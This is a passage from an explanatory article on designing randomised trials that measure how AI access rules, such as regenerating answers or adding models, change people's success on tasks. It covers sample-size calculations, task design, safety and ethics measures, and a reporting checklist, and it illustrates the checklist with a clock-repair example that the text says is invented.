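Detecting the 8-point gain takes almost four times as many people as detecting the 12-point gain. The smaller gain accounts for a factor of 2.25, because the formula divides by the square of the gain. The rest comes from chance variation, which grows as success rates approach 50%. On benchmarks, taking a vote among answers or adding a second model often raises scores by only a few points, so the bottom row may be the most realistic. It requires more than 5,000 people, which no laboratory trial is likely to recruit.

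Even the middle row would require 918 people, with 106 in an internet-only arm and 406 in each of two AI arms. That is six times as many as took part in Hong and colleagues' trial. They planned for a much larger difference, 18.8% against 40.4%, with 90% power and a one-sided test. Putting the figures for those choices into the formula (1.28 and 1.645 in place of 0.84 and 1.96) gives 75 per arm, as they reported. Their assumed success rates proved far too high, which is a good reason to run a larger pilot first. A one-sided test needs fewer people because it can detect a difference in only one direction, but it would be a mistake for access rules, since extra answers may make participants do worse.

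Two common complications raise the numbers further. If researchers test two comparisons and hold each to a 2.5% significance level to keep the overall error rate near 5%, each arm needs 492 people instead of 406. Naming one main comparison in advance avoids this. Dropouts increase the number needed even more. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 25 of 153 people left early or missed too many sessions. If 16% of people leave and count as failures, success rates of 17% and 25% fall to about 14% and 21%, and each arm needs 504 people.

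Researchers who want to test both regenerating and additional models can use fewer participants by crossing the two permissions in four arms, which allow neither, only regenerating, only additional models, or both. With about 203 people in each arm, 406 may regenerate and 406 may not, and the same split applies to additional models. That takes 812 people, compared with 1,218 for three separate arms of 406. The smaller number is enough only if the two permissions don't affect each other much. They might well interact, since someone who already has four models may gain little from regenerating. Detecting an interaction as large as the effects themselves would take about four times as many people.

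### Getting more out of each person

Giving each person several tasks reduces the number of people, but ten tasks by one person are less informative than one task each by ten people, because a strong participant tends to do well on all of them. If r is the correlation between one person's results on any two tasks, ten tasks are worth 10 ÷ (1 + 9r) separate people. For 17% against 25%, this gives:

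| Correlation between a person's tasks | Ten tasks are worth | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 people | 78 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 people | 151 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 people | 260 |

The tasks in a ten-task trial have to be short, so the trial measures the gain on short tasks, but many long projects fail for reasons that don't arise in an hour. The result also depends on which tasks the researchers chose, and adding participants doesn't make those ten tasks more representative.

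The trial needs even fewer participants if each person does five tasks under one rule and five under the other, because differences between people then cancel out. With a correlation of 0.3, about 57 people in total could be enough, assuming the rule has the same effect on everyone. However, a participant who has seen five answers contradict each other may go on doubting single answers after the rule changes, which would make the two rules look more alike than they are. Randomising the order balances the effects of practice and tiredness across the two rules, but it doesn't remove this carry-over from the first rule.

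Software could decide at random, for each question, whether to show the participant a second answer. Fifty people making 20 decisions each would provide 1,000 decisions. Researchers could then measure precisely how a second answer changes the next decision. They could not measure how it changes the outcome of a project, because every participant would have seen a second answer for some questions and not for others.

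A finer outcome measure, such as the number of steps completed, also makes an effect easier to detect. If the number of steps people complete in a ten-step task has a standard deviation of 2.5, researchers would need about 175 people per arm to detect an average gain of 0.75 steps. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks with separate segments that participants can attempt even after failing an earlier one, so that everyone provides evidence about every segment. But completing more steps does not necessarily mean finishing the task, as Hong and colleagues' results showed. Restarting people after each failure also hides how failures compound. Researchers should therefore report final success as well, even when the trial is too small to test for an effect on it.

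Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that uplift trials should aim for statistical power. They argue that people differ so much in aptitude and motivation that researchers would learn more from a detailed description of what happened at each stage. They are probably right if the goal is to find out why a second answer helps or fails, and twenty carefully observed people might be enough for that. But observation can't distinguish a three-point gain from chance. If a decision depends on the size of the gain, researchers have to count successes in randomised groups, perhaps on short tasks, and use the observations to judge how far the result applies to long ones.

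They also suggest making a task harder with time limits, incomplete materials or mislabelled samples, so that few people finish without AI. A tight time limit suits a comparison of AI with the internet, but it could leave participants no time to get second answers. Incomplete materials or mislabelled samples are therefore a better choice for a trial of access rules.

### Keeping the trial safe

A trial of access rules rarely needs a dangerous task, because it measures how people handle several answers. For laboratory work, Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety ahead of every other requirement. They recommend observing participants at all times and ensuring that the materials, and anything participants could plausibly make from them by mistake, are harmless. Hong and colleagues chose tasks with materials that didn't belong together, so that completing all the tasks would not amount to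 a hazardous project.

The harmless task still has to resemble the dangerous one in relevant ways. NIST recommends that substitute tasks in tests of safeguards be at least as easy as causing the real harm. Failure on an easier task then gives some reassurance, but success doesn't prove that the harder one is possible. To test access rules, the two tasks should also produce similar patterns of mistakes. If models often disagree on the harmless task but make the same mistakes on the dangerous one, the trial will overstate the value of a second opinion. Authorised staff can check this without participants by running both sets of questions on the models under secure conditions and comparing how often the answers conflict.

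An ethics board should review the plan before recruitment. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend this even where the law doesn't require it. Hong and colleagues told participants that they could withdraw without losing pay for time already spent. Their advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. The Frontier Model Forum, one of the trial's funders, had a representative on that board. The funders advised on the trial's design but had no authority over it.

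Generous access rules create risks. Training for participants should use generic exercises, because participants keep the skill afterwards. Logs from a sensitive trial bring together many models' best answers on one subject, so only a few named people should be able to read them, on an isolated system. To interpret the result, readers need the access rules, the number of repeats and the success rates, which researchers can publish without the questions and answers.

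### What to report

A short list of entries would cover most of what published trials leave unclear. Every detail in this completed example is invented. Participants had to identify the fault in a stopped mechanical clock using photographs and a sound recording.

| Item | Completed example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to correct earlier trials that banned regenerating |
| Participants | 930 adults who had never repaired a clock |
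| Task and time | One of 60 clocks each; three hours in every arm, including reading |
| Arms | Internet only (110 people); one model with follow-up questions but no regenerating (410); the same model with regenerating (410) |
| Model | One named version, unchanged throughout, with its usual safeguards |
| Other models, aggregation tools and agents | Forbidden in every arm; the software blocked them |
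| Query limit | 200 per person; nobody reached it |
| Regenerating | Permitted by a button or a new conversation; not taught or built in |
| Training and pay | One hour on using AI for everyone, before assignment; hourly pay plus a bonus for the right fault |
| Planned comparison | The two AI arms, with 80% power to detect 17% against 25% |
| Success | Internet 6 of 110 (5.5%); without regenerating 70 of 410 (17.1%); with regenerating 82 of 410 (20.0%) |
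| Main result | Regenerating added 2.9 points (95% interval −2.4 to 8.2) |
| What people did | With regenerating permitted, they asked 8,200 questions and repeated 820; 246 of the repeats brought a conflicting answer |
| What they chose | In 150 conflicts exactly one answer was right, and people acted on it in 90 |
| Model alone | 31% with one answer; 34% with a vote of ten; at least one of ten right on 46% |
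| Safety and publication | Harmless task; ethics board approved; access rules and counts published, conversations kept private |

The main result doesn't show that regenerating helps, and it doesn't quite exclude the 8-point gain the researchers planned for. But the logs narrow the possible reasons for the small difference. People repeated only one question in ten, and when exactly one of two conflicting answers was right, they picked it 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 2.9-point difference therefore estimates what permission to regenerate adds for beginners who seldom use it. To estimate the gain from repeating every question, the researchers would have to run another arm with the repeats built in.
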